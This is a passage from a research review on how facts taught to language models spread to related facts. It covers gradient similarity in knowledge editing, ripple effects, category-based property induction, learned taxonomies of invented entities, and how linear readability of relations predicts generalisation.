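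Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine similarity between two gradients, computed before the edit:

GradSim = cos(∇P("United States" | "DiCaprio is a citizen of"), ∇P("English" | "DiCaprio speaks"))

Qin and colleagues applied two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, to GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. They compared GradSim with how well each related fact had updated and found a correlation as high as 0.85. The data fell into two clusters, which they attribute to successful and failed edits, so part of the correlation may reflect the gap between the clusters rather than a steady relationship. They note that they have not established cause and effect.

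After the edit, both models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The paper's abstract associates its failure cases with very low GradSim, but the measured similarity for negation was very high. The plain and negated sentences depend on much the same weights, so an edit to one makes the same answer more likely in the other. The formula predicts this, and the implication-trained LoCo-LM behaved similarly, scoring 0.01 on negation.

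Low gradient similarity (GradSim) can keep a new fact from carrying over to questions it should affect. When Qin and colleagues edited a fact in Chinese or English and asked about it in the other language, GradSim was close to zero and the new fact rarely carried over, although the two questions meant the same thing. In a third kind of failure, the wrong answer spread to other questions. An edited model asked which language DiCaprio speaks might answer "Syria", which had a much higher gradient similarity to the edited fact than "Arabic" did.

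A high GradSim therefore indicates that two answers will change together, whether or not they logically should. However, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in an answer's probability for facts that should have stayed the same after an edit.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, predicted an edit's side effects better from representations than from gradients. They measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for different facts' subjects at a single middle layer. Across three models and five editing methods, these similarities had rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.92 with the size of the side effects, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. The highest correlations are probably optimistic, because Baser and colleagues selected pairs of facts to cover a wide range of side effects, which tends to strengthen correlations.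 Their layer-by-layer analysis also gives lower correlations for Llama 3 than their main comparison does on the same measure (0.62 to 0.71, compared with 0.80 to 0.88).

The success of plain cosine similarity here doesn't validate the LoCo-LM grid. Methods such as ROME alter weights in a few middle layers, close to where Baser and colleagues took their vectors, so this case closely resembles the linear readout. Fine-tuning usually changes weights in many layers. Baser and colleagues also measured only how much an answer changed, not whether it became more or less likely. Explaining why a model learned that sparrows can fly requires knowing the direction of the change as well.

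### Wanted and unwanted spread

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. Across the five methods, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did, but 64.7% of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same became wrong.

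The closer a fact's vector was to that of the edited fact, the more often the edit corrupted it. Closeness also helped the wanted changes, but only up to a point. Very close facts sometimes updated less well because they needed different new answers, as with the albatross and the penguin, whose vectors are nearly identical. Similarity between gradients correlated more strongly with the wanted changes than with the damage. Huang, Liu and colleagues treat all these patterns as correlations because they did not vary the similarity themselves.

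Editing a fact can also cause errors well beyond its immediate neighbours. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a network of 432,562 facts, in which two facts are neighbours if they share an entity. They fine-tuned models on false replacements, such as Lyon as the capital of France, and mixed in 500 unrelated questions to protect other knowledge. They then counted how many previously correct answers became wrong one to five links away from the edited facts.

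In all four models, popular facts were more likely than rare ones to become wrong after an update nearby. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call a fact popular if many facts in the network point to its answer, as they do to "United States". The result may be surprising, because models have more trouble learning rare facts. The researchers acknowledge that the type of question may partly explain it, since some questions naturally have popular answers.

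The claim that updates to popular facts also cause more damage has weaker support. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3.5-9B and noisy in the other models. But in a later experiment on Qwen3.5-9B with ten updates per group, 85.1% of tested facts became wrong after updates to rare facts, compared with 80.5% after updates to popular ones.

The effect of model size is just as unclear. One caption in the paper describes larger models as less stable, but the overall rates don't support that:

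| Model | Previously correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21.3% |

The largest model was the most stable, and a mid-sized one was the least. The comparison is rough because each model was tested only on questions it had answered correctly beforehand, and Gemma belongs to a different family from the other three.

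Zhang, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the similarity of two entities' names and whether an error spread from one to the other. This is compatible with the similarity account, because they compared spelling, and a model can represent "sparrow" and "wren" as similar although the words look nothing alike. The risk of an error spreading did rise to 63.5% when the names were very similar, but these cases made up less than 1% of the pairs.

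Another of their experiments is a better test of similarity. To limit errors, they penalised the model during training for changing its answers to 100 chosen questions. If an update mainly causes errors on similar questions, protecting the questions most similar to it should work best. Protecting popular facts worked better in all four comparisons, across two models and two sets of updates. On one set, 55.7% of Gemma's answers became wrong when popular facts were protected, compared with 77.7% when similar questions were protected and 76.5% with no protection. However, they chose the similar questions using cosine similarity from a separate sentence model, so these may not have been the questions Gemma represented as similar.

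## Whether a new property spreads along categories

Someone who hears that robins have sesamoid bones will probably expect sparrows to have them too, but will be much less sure about whales. Psychologists call this *property induction*. In *Category-based induction*, Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues (1990) studied it using short arguments such as "Grizzly bears love onions. Therefore, all bears love onions." They counted an argument as strong to the extent that believing the premise leads people to believe the conclusion.

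Experimenters usually pick properties that participants know nothing about, so that the answers depend on how people relate the two animals. A researcher can do the same with a language model by inventing a property, such as "can dax". If training on "a robin can dax" makes the model more confident that a sparrow can dax than that a zebra can, the difference must come from how the model relates these animals.

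### Stored categories or computed similarity

In 1969, Collins and Quillian proposed that people store categories in a hierarchy and use it to infer properties. Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic later tested this proposal in *Semantic Memory Redux*. In such a hierarchy, "sparrow" sits under "bird" and "bird" under "animal". Inferring properties from it amounts to following a rule that anything true of all birds applies equally to every bird.

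Sloman (1998), in *Categorical Inference Is Not a Tree*, found that people often don't apply a category's properties to its members. His participants agreed that stereos are electronic equipment, but when told that all electronic equipment has parts made of germanium, they frequently failed to conclude that stereos do. Their judgements tended to track how similar the two categories were. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, recount that people also extended new properties from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins, while agreeing that both are birds. Sloman concluded that people might be computing similarity rather than consulting a stored hierarchy.

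Similarity doesn't explain everything either. The psychologist Susan Gelman points out that belonging to the same category can guide inference even between things that look different, such as typical lizards and legless ones. The kind of property matters too. Misra notes in a 2021 research proposal, *On Semantic Cognition, Inductive Generalization, and Language Models*, that people may extend a biological property from robins to swans but a behavioural one from hawks to tigers. The phrase "can dax" doesn't indicate whether the property is biological or behavioural.

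Most members of a category resemble one another, so the two accounts usually predict the same answer. Their predictions differ for an unusual member, such as a penguin among birds, and for a lookalike from another category, such as a dolphin, which resembles a fish but is a mammal.

### How similarity alone can produce categories

A network can behave as if it had a hierarchy without storing one. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyses a network consisting only of two layers of weights. Its input is an item, such as a canary, and its output is a list of the item's properties. Between the two layers, the network represents item i as a vector hᵢ.

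Suppose the network then learns that item i has a new property, and only the weights leading from these vectors to that property change. Saxe and colleagues showed that the network extends the property to another item j with strength

(hᵢ · hⱼ) / ‖hᵢ‖²

This is the same inner product that determined how much a training step on the albatross affected the sparrow. Saxe and colleagues added an explanation of how the vectors come to differ.

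The network learns distinctions between items one after another, starting with those that explain the most about the items' properties. The time it takes to learn a distinction of strength s is roughly proportional to 1/s. In hierarchical data, broad distinctions are the strongest, so the network separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish.

A small example, adapted from theirs, shows the effect on a new property. A canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow. The two animals can move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. What all four share has a strength of √7, the distinction between animals and plants √3, and the distinctions within each pair 1. If we treat the learning as happening in separate stages and teach the network a new property of canaries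 at each one, the property spreads like this, where 1 means as strongly as for the canary itself:

| What the network has learned so far | Spread to salmon | Spread to oak |
|---|---|---|
| Only what all four share | 1 | 1 |
| Also animals from plants | 1 | 0.21 |
| Also canaries from salmon | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The property spreads to everything at first, then only to the other animal, and finally not very far. Saxe and colleagues compare this narrowing with studies of children, who tend to extend a new fact to distantly related things when young and only to closely related ones when older.

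The network also makes temporary mistakes about properties it is still learning. Its output for "a salmon can fly" should be 0, but in the example it is 0.25 after the first stage and 0.5 after the second, because a salmon has so much in common with a canary. It returns to 0 only when the network separates the two. A researcher who tested the network halfway through training would see it overgeneralise from birds to fish.

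The same mathematics applies to a new item with a familiar property. After learning only that a "blick" can move, the network also assigns it other properties whose vectors are close to that of "can move". The network uses no rule in either case, although the result looks like reasoning about categories.

### Teaching a model that robins can dax

Language models are far more complicated than this network, so finding out whether a new property spreads along categories in them takes an experiment. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) ran one in *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models*. They changed the weights of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT models, the largest of which had 355 million parameters. In their wug tests, by contrast, the new information was only in the prompt.

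Fine-tuning first trained each model to classify sentences such as "a cat has fur" as true or false. The true sentences came from a survey in which people listed properties of everyday things, cleaned up to cover 521 concepts and 3,735 properties. Each was matched with a false sentence about a similar concept, so a property of zebras might be assigned to another animal rather than to a table. The test used only properties absent from the fine-tuning data. The models reached an F1 of 0.78 or 0.79, compared with 0.66 for guessing, so they could classify sentences about unfamiliar properties moderately well.

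They taught each model that between one and five animals from the same category had an invented property, training it until it accepted every such sentence. They then measured the average log-probability of "true" for three groups of animals: the rest of the category, an equal number of animals from other categories whose vectors were closest to those of the trained animals, and an equal number of random animals from other categories. They reset the model and repeated this 2,400 times with different animals and properties.

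In all three models, the property spread significantly more within the category than to either outside group. The comparison with the closest outsiders matters most because it directly tests whether resemblance explains the spread. However, Misra and colleagues measured closeness at the models' first layer, before the models combine a word with its context. Deeper layers may place robins and sparrows much closer together than the first layer does.

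The models leaned towards answering "true" about the new property even for animals outside the category. The average scores in the plots run from roughly −0.6 to −0.2, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.55 to 0.82. Every training sentence about the new property was true, and nothing discouraged a general drift towards that answer. Comparing the groups cancels the drift, but since the models favoured "true" for both, the category affected their confidence more than their answers.

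Animals in the same category tend to share properties, and the first round of fine-tuning had taught the models many of those properties. The new property spread further between animals that had more of these properties in common. To separate this effect from that of category, Misra and colleagues looked for animals that shared more listed properties with another category than with their own. They found six: the dolphin, whale, turtle, slug, snail and hippo. In 48 trials per model, new properties of these animals still spread more to their own category.

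That rules out a simple count of shared properties from fine-tuning, but resemblance in a wider sense could still explain the result. Text about dolphins often calls them mammals, and pretraining on it may have moved the dolphin's vector towards those of other mammals. Misra and colleagues suggest that the models' preference for categories reflects what they learned in pretraining, but say they can't identify its source precisely.

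### From a category to its members

Rodriguez and colleagues tested inference from a category to its members, the more rule-like direction, in four newer models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their prompts asked, for example, whether corgis are daxable given that dogs are daxable. Because the premise was in the prompt, these results concern how a model uses its existing categories, not how fine-tuning spreads a fact. The ConceptNet test of LoCo-LMs covered the same direction but included no properties that the subclasses lack.

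The data contain 2,016 pairs of a category and a member, such as "bird" and "robin", and as many pairs that don't belong together. Half of the mismatched pairs are as similar as possible and half are as dissimilar as possible. There are two sets of mismatched pairs, one built using a similarity measure derived from text and the other using people's judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out. On the second measure, a bee (0.92) is more similar to "bird" than a penguin is (0.82), so a model that relies on this kind of similarity should go wrong on such cases.

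*Category sensitivity* is the share of pairs for which a model prefers "yes" when the second thing belongs to the first and "no" when it doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The correlation is between the model's preference for "yes" and how similar the two things in the pair are.

| Model | Category sensitivity, text measure | Category sensitivity, human measure | Correlation, text measure | Correlation, human measure |
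|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.65 |

The models also answered "no" to 83–98% of questions in which the premise and the conclusion mentioned different invented properties, so their answers did not depend only on the pair of nouns.

The correlations alone don't show that the models used similarity. Real members are similar to their category, and half of the non-members are as dissimilar as possible, so a model that followed categories perfectly would also produce a positive correlation. Comparisons within each group are better evidence. Among both members and non-members, the models were on average more confident about the similar ones. But their average answer was mostly above 0.5 for members, even dissimilar ones, and seldom above 0.5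 for non-members. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that people could work in a similar way, where the category determines whether a property carries over and similarity affects how strongly.

They then looked inside the models for a place that records whether the second thing is a kind of the first. Their method, *distributed alignment search*, learns a set of directions in a model's activations. They copy the values along these directions from one prompt into another and check whether the answer changes as it should. For example, copying from a prompt about birds and robins into one about birds and orchids should change the answer from "no" to "yes".

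Copying worked on 80–90% of ordinary test pairs. Rodriguez and colleagues repeated the test on only the difficult pairs, which were dissimilar members and similar non-members. With the text measure, the success rate fell only slightly, to 81–85%. With the human measure, it fell from 80–85% to 63–67%. They conclude that category and similarity are entangled in the models' representations.

How entangled they are evidently depends on how similarity is measured. The drop may also partly reflect the earlier finding about the models' answers. Half of the pairs are difficult, so a model that gets 80% of all pairs right gets only 60% of the difficult ones right if all its mistakes are on those. Copying activations between prompts can't be expected to produce correct answers that the model itself doesn't give.

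### A tree of invented entities

Nobody can know exactly what a model read about real animals in pretraining. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, removed this uncertainty by inventing both the entities and the properties. They also trained models with ordinary next-word prediction, whereas Misra and colleagues had used true-or-false labels.

Their entities are the eight end points of a tree with three levels of two-way branching. Each branching point has two properties, which every entity below it inherits. Entities in the same lowest-level pair therefore share six properties, those in the same half of the tree but different pairs share four, and those in different halves share only two. All the names are pseudowords, so a typical fact is "bisder gruffles deakly". No sentence names a category or describes the tree, so a model can discover the groups only from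 which entities share which properties.

One entity, "bisder" in the paper's example, has an extra property that no other entity has in training. The experiment measures whether this property spreads to "ruper", the other member of its pair. For comparison, each of the six entities outside the pair has an extra property of its own.

| Score | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Probability of the extra property for the entity trained with it | Bisder chubbles bragely |
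| Within-category spread | Probability of the same property for the other member of the pair | Ruper chubbles bragely |
| Across-category spread | Average probability, for that same member, of the extra properties of the other six | Ruper chubbles rourly |

The *induction advantage* is the difference between the last two scores in log-probabilities, averaged over twelve ways of phrasing the sentence:

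advantage = log p(bisder's property | ruper) − average of log p(another entity's property | ruper)

With natural logarithms, an advantage of 1 means that the model assigns the property of ruper's partner about 2.7 times the probability of a typical property from outside the pair. The competing phrases had the same verb and equally long endings, so that a model couldn't favour one for its length. Ten of the twelve phrasings were absent from training.

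Sobotka and colleagues mixed these facts into the continued pretraining of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. They resumed each model's training from a checkpoint, an intermediate copy of its weights, and otherwise used the text it would have been trained on anyway. For the first 5,000 steps, four of the 32 passages in each batch contained invented facts, which made up about 2–4% of the text.

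All three scores rose. Memorisation settled highest, followed by spread within the pair and then spread from outside it, as the tree predicts. The order was the same in Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, averaged over three runs with entirely new vocabularies. It also held in Pythia 160M with batches of the original size, in which invented facts made up only about 0.1% of the text, although the scores were lower and separated more slowly.

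In the study's most informative control, Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties and kept only the extra ones, and the two kinds of spread became indistinguishable. The names, sentence patterns and extra properties were still there, so the advantage came from the shared properties.

### Recovering the tree from the model

If Saxe and colleagues' theory applies to language models, entities that share more of the tree should have more similar vectors. Sobotka and colleagues compared vectors from a middle layer and found this pattern, with cosine similarity highest within pairs and lowest between the two halves of the tree. They then used a clustering program to join the eight entities into pairs, the pairs into fours and the fours into one tree. The result matched the true tree perfectly for OLMo 2 1B and nearly perfectly for Pythia 160M. Before training on the invented facts,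 neither model's vectors produced the right tree.

The program always produces a balanced tree, so the shape was guaranteed to be right and only the placement of the entities could be wrong. The entities can be placed in 315 ways, so a perfect match by luck is unlikely, though each published tree comes from a single run.

A tree in a model's representations is not evidence that the model contains a mechanism for reasoning about categories. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, reached similar trees from word counts alone. For each pair of words, they compared how often the two occur near each other with how often they would by chance:

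M = (P_both − P₁P₂) / ½(P_both + P₁P₂)

They found that M falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between two words in WordNet's hierarchy. "Tree" and "plant", for example, occur together more than "tree" and "organism" do. They used this to prove that the main directions in the resulting word vectors first separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones. They confirmed the pattern in word2vec, a simple method that predates large language models, and in the vectors that the language model Gemma 2B uses to choose its output words.

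### More training helps, larger models do worse

The induction advantage grew with the amount of ordinary text a model had been trained on before fine-tuning on the invented facts. Sobotka and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from throughout the original training of Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, using the same learning rate for each, and found a stronger advantage in later checkpoints, with a few exceptions. The ordinary text contained nothing about bisders or rupers, so it must have improved the models' general ability to learn groups from shared properties.

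Model size had the opposite effect. Among Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and between OLMo 2 1B and 7B, the advantage tended to shrink as models grew, although all were trained on the same invented facts. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can quickly memorise each fact separately, while a small one has to be more efficient and represent what a group has in common. In support of this, they found that larger Pythia models memorised the extra property faster and had a smaller advantage during the first 1,000 steps.

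The canary and salmon example suggests a related explanation. Bisder and ruper share six properties and differ only in the extra one, so a model that fits the training data perfectly has to tell them apart. In the example, the spread between partners drops from 1 to 0.37 at that stage. Larger models may just reach that stage sooner. An average over 1,000 steps can't show whether their advantage rose and fell or never rose much.

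Neither explanation implies that large models are worse at induction in general. Developers normally train larger models on more data, but Sobotka and colleagues held the data fixed, and they suggest that larger models may need more exposure before they group entities. Each model also kept the learning rate from its original training run, so the models differed in learning rate as well as size. The largest has 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The result shows that a model can recall a new fact very well and still generalise poorly from it.

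### Forgetting and regrouping

When the invented facts stopped after 5,000 steps and ordinary training continued, both memorisation and the induction advantage decayed within a few hundred steps, so the groups lasted no longer than the individual facts. Rules taught by fine-tuning could fade in the same way if the model is then trained on something else, although the decay might be slower for familiar entities such as birds, which ordinary text keeps mentioning.

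In another experiment, Sobotka and colleagues trained models on one tree and then on a second that grouped the same entities differently. The old grouping faded, but the models learned the new one less well than models that had not been trained on the first tree. The researchers interpret this as interference from what remained of the old grouping.

Changing the grouping in the prompt was easier. The researchers trained Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B on the shared properties only and gave the extra properties in the prompt. After a few repetitions, the models extended a property within its pair more than across pairs, so groups stored in the weights can guide what a model infers from facts in its prompt. When the prompt instead listed properties that implied a different grouping, the models came to follow that grouping.

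### Rule use or graded resemblance

A model that follows the rule "if X is a bird, X can dax" should extend the property equally to every bird and to nothing else. None of these experiments found that pattern. In the studies with real categories, models also extended new properties to non-members, and they did so more readily for similar members than for dissimilar ones. But similarity as the researchers measured it doesn't fully explain the answers, since models extended properties from dolphins to other mammals and usually answered "yes" for unusual members of a category.

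Pretraining already gives members of a category similar vectors, which would explain most of this, since a new property spreads along whatever those vectors share. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, found that knowledge from text and resemblance both contribute. They connected language models to an image encoder and trained them without category labels for the pictures, and the models could still name the categories of pictured objects. When the researchers deliberately mismatched images and names, the models could still do this only if the images within each category looked alike.

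*Latent Taxonomies* can't show whether a model extends bisder's property to ruper because their vectors are close or because it has learned a rule like "if X gruffles deakly, X chubbles bragely". The entities in a pair are by design also the most similar ones, so both explanations predict the same scores. The across-category score also averages over all six entities outside the pair, so it doesn't show whether the spread fades gradually with distance in the tree or stops at the edge of the pair.

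Adding an exception to the tree would distinguish a rule based on the two properties unique to bisder's pair from overall resemblance. The exception would have those two properties but share most of its others with the opposite half of the tree, as a whale shares its shape and habitat with fish. Researchers could then compare how strongly bisder's extra property spreads to this entity and to one that resembles bisder in everything except those two properties. It should spread more to the first if the model uses the rule, and more to the second if the model relies on overall resemblance.

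## Which existing knowledge a new relation can build on

Teaching a model that robins can dax makes it more confident that sparrows can too, because it already represents the two birds as related. But a model knows many things about any familiar entity. It may know Munich's continent, country, language and rough population, each of which groups Munich with different places. A model taught a new fact about Paris could extend it to places that share some of these properties with Paris, but not to places that share others.

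Mehri and Schütze call a known fact *active* if it helps a model generalise when it learns something new, and *inert* if the model can recall it but gets no such help from it. The same fact might be active in one task and inert in another. They wanted to predict, before any fine-tuning, which relations would support generalisation.

### The relabelling experiment

Their experiment builds an artificial relation on top of a real one:

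1. Choose a relation that the model met in pretraining, such as which continent a place is in.
2. Pair each answer with a random animal. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra".
3. Fine-tune the model on the animals for some of the places, without mentioning continents or the pairing.
4. Ask for the animals of the remaining places.

The correct label for entity u is π(e(u)), where e(u) is the original answer for u and π is the random pairing. For Munich, the original answer is Europe, which π maps to "crab".

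The training sentences describe an imaginary novel, so the model isn't learning false claims about the real world. One of them ends "The emblem of Italy shows the crab". Each place appears in four differently worded sentences, and the test uses a fifth wording, about a medallion.

Because the labels are random, the model cannot have learned Munich's animal in pretraining, and Munich is missing from the fine-tuning data. The score gives each label equal weight, so a model that ignores the entity scores low. With five labels, always answering "crab" scores 20%.

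Success still depends on pretraining. The question about Munich doesn't mention Europe, so the model can only answer "crab" by using something it already represents about Munich, Paris and Italy alike.

### Recall and linear readability

Mehri and Schütze measured three things for each relation. Their name for linear readability is "Pre-linearity".

| Measure | Model | What it measures | Entities |
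|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Before fine-tuning | Accuracy on the original relation, such as completing "Paris is located in" | Those used for fine-tuning |
| Linear readability | Before fine-tuning | How accurately a linear classifier predicts the original answer from the model's vector for the entity | Those used for fine-tuning |
| Generalisation | After fine-tuning | Accuracy on the new labels | Those left out |

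The linear classifier is a *probe*, a small program that a researcher trains on a model's internal vectors to find out what information they contain. Mehri and Schütze took the vector h at the last piece of the entity's name and reduced it to 16 numbers:

zₖ = vₖ · (h − μ) / σₖ, for k = 1 to 16

Here μ is the average vector, v₁ to v₁₆ are the 16 directions along which the entities' vectors differ most, and σₖ is the spread along direction k. The probe then scores each possible answer using only a weighted sum of the 16 numbers plus a constant, and turns the scores into probabilities.

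The probe was trained on nine-tenths of the fine-tuning entities and used to predict the answers for the other tenth, and this was repeated until every entity had a prediction. Readability is the accuracy of these predictions, with each answer weighted equally, minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. The calculation excludes the entities left out of fine-tuning.

A model could recall two relations equally well but generalise from only one. As an invented example, suppose a model represents each town with two numbers. The first is 1 for northern towns and −1 for southern ones, and the second is 1 for coastal towns and −1 for inland ones. One relation is the town's hemisphere, and the other is whether the town pays a tax that applies only to northern coastal towns and southern inland ones.

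Now "crab" replaces "northern" and "taxed", and "zebra" replaces "southern" and "untaxed". Each relation has its own linear readout, trained on three towns, with the southern inland one, (−1, −1), left out. A positive score means "crab". With a suitable step size, one training step adds the crab towns' vectors to the weights and subtracts the zebra towns' vectors. It also raises the constant by 1 for each crab town and lowers it by 1 for each zebra town.

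| Relation | Weights | Constant | Score for (1, 1) | Score for (1, −1) | Score for (−1, 1) | Score for the town left out | Its correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemisphere | (3, −1) | +1 | 3 | 5 | −3 | −1, "zebra" | Zebra |
| Tax | (1, 1) | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3, "zebra" | Crab |

The readout gets all the training towns right for both relations, but it gets the remaining town right only for the hemisphere. No linear readout can get all four towns right on the tax, because the answer depends on how the two numbers combine. A network with non-linear layers could still recall who pays it. Fine-tuning a real model changes those layers too, so the model might learn the new labels for the tax, but it would have more to learn than for the hemisphere.

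### Readability against recall

Mehri and Schütze tested 70 relations on 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model learned the labels of its fine-tuning entities perfectly, so differences in generalisation did not come from failure to learn the training data. Mehri and Schütze calculated correlations across the 70 relations separately for each model. Controlling for a factor means removing whatever that factor can predict from both of the measures being correlated, then correlating what is left.

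| Measure correlated with generalisation | Lowest and highest of the 11 models |
|---|---|
| Readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Readability, controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Readability, controlling for recall, number of answers, number of fine-tuning entities and how often the entities appear in text | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

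The result hardly depended on the choice of words, pairings or training seeds. In the smallest model, the correlation with readability stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 when the animals were replaced with words from 13 other categories. Three runs of that model with different pairings and training seeds gave correlations of 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92.

Recall matters, but much of its correlation with generalisation comes from its overlap with readability. When Mehri and Schütze controlled for readability and used ranks instead of raw scores, recall's correlation with generalisation was only 0.25 to 0.42. In three of the 11 models, it was too uncertain to rule out zero.

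This comparison may be somewhat unfair to recall. One of the relations sorts towns into population bands, the lowest running from 150 to 39,653 people. A model could represent Kiruna's approximate population without having learned where the researchers drew the boundaries. The probe and the fine-tuned model both learn the boundaries from labelled examples, whereas in the recall test the model has to give the band directly. This difference would favour readability as a predictor even if the model's information about town sizes were equally available to the probe and in the recall test.

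The models' mistakes provide a more detailed test. If a fine-tuned model answers "zebra" for Munich, and "zebra" was paired with "Asia", reversing the pairing turns the mistake into "Asia". Mehri and Schütze did this for 37,571 errors and checked whether each recovered answer was among the top three for that entity from either the probe or the model before fine-tuning. They also checked simpler explanations, such as the model giving the most common answer in training. When several explanations matched an error, they split the credit equally among them.

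Of the errors, 21.5% were attributed to the probe's top answers. Shuffling each model's wrong answers among its errors, to estimate how much of this was coincidence, reduced the share to 8.8%. For the original model's top answers, the share was 11.5%, and 7.3% after shuffling. The probe therefore predicts something about individual entities as well as about whole relations. However, about two-thirds of the errors were attributed to the simpler explanations or remained unexplained.

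### Linear relational embeddings

The idea that a linear structure could help a system infer missing facts is older than today's language models. In 2000, Paccanaro and Hinton, in *Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space*, proposed *linear relational embeddings*. Their system learns a vector for each entity and a matrix, a grid of numbers, for each relation. Multiplying the vector a by the matrix R should give a vector close to that of the answer, b:

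R · a ≈ b

One of their tests used the digits 0 to 9 and nine operations, such as adding 3, wrapping around from 9 to 0. They trained the system on 70 of the 90 possible facts, and it completed all 90 correctly. It had placed the digits around a circle and learned each operation as a rotation. Adding 3 moves every digit around the circle by the same angle, so the system can apply it to a digit whose result it never saw.

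Paccanaro and Hinton also trained their system on two family trees containing 112 facts, leaving out 12, which it completed correctly. Every person in those 12 still appeared in other facts used for training. Paccanaro and Hinton point out that the system could not learn a vector for an entity that appeared in no training facts. In the relabelling experiment, pretraining supplies the vector for Munich.

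The designers of a language model don't build in a matrix for each relation, but the model may compute some relations in nearly the same way. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this on 47 relations, mainly with the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. They approximated the model's computation as

o ≈ βWs + b

where s is the model's vector for the entity at a middle layer and o is the final vector, from which the model chooses its next word. They estimated W and b from eight examples by measuring how small changes in s affected o. The factor β corrects for a tendency to underestimate the size of the change.

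For almost half of the relations, this linear approximation gave the same answer as the full model more than 60% of the time. It did much worse on some other relations, even where the model's own answers were correct. For example, GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time. They suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

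They also inverted the approximation to calculate how to change an entity's vector so that the model would give a different answer, such as guitar instead of trumpet for Miles Davis. These edits often worked, which is evidence that models use the linear information when they answer.

Knowledge of companies' chief executives looks like a good example of inert knowledge, but the relabelling experiment could not include it. The experiment required at least five entities for each answer, and companies rarely share a chief executive.

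### What the correlation leaves open

Mehri and Schütze did not change a relation's readability to measure the effect on generalisation, so something else could be responsible for both readability and generalisation. One candidate is how often an entity and its answer appear together in pretraining text. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted these joint appearances for 25 relations and found a correlation of 0.82 with how well linear edits worked, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the entity alone.

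The relabelling study controlled for how often an entity appears, but not for how often it appears together with its attribute, such as Munich with Europe. Frequent joint mentions might help a model generalise for reasons unrelated to linearity. They might also help by making the continent linearly readable, and controlling for them would then remove part of the effect under study.

It is also unclear whether linearity itself matters, because the controls did not include a non-linear probe. Readability may partly reflect how easily any learner could pick up the grouping from a few examples. The probe also uses only the 16 directions along which entities differ most, so it would give a low score to a relation that the model encodes linearly in a less prominent direction.

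Prominence seems to matter. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, investigated why linear approximations match a model's answers 87.5% of the time for countries' capitals but only 7.5% for people's fathers. Without using any information about the relation, they estimated what OLMo 3 7B was ready to output about each entity after the neutral phrase "is known for". The higher this estimate ranked the model's eventual answers, the more accurate the linear approximation tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations.

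They conclude that how well a linear approximation can recover a relation depends largely on what the entity's representation already makes available. There were exceptions among relations with few possible answers. For example, no first name is known mainly for its gender, but the linear approximation does well on gender because it only has to choose between two options.

Experiments with much simpler networks suggest a possible mechanism. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer models on random facts. Each entity's vector came to resemble a sum of vectors, one for each of its attributes, and a small network selected the requested attribute. When the researchers froze this network and gave the entities suitable vectors for an entirely new set of facts, it retrieved the new facts without further training.

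If large models work similarly, the vectors for Paris and Munich both contain a part for "Europe", and fine-tuning only has to connect that part to "crab". A direct test would be to remove the linearly readable information about continents from a model's vectors, confirm that the model can still recall the continents by other means, and then fine-tune it on the animals. Generalisation should fail if it depends on the linearly readable information.

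### Shared labels and unique identifiers

"Crab" is an arbitrary label that Munich shares with every other European place, but many arbitrary labels belong to only one thing. For example, the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do and where in the cell they do it, gives each term its own identifier, such as GO:0005634 for "nucleus".

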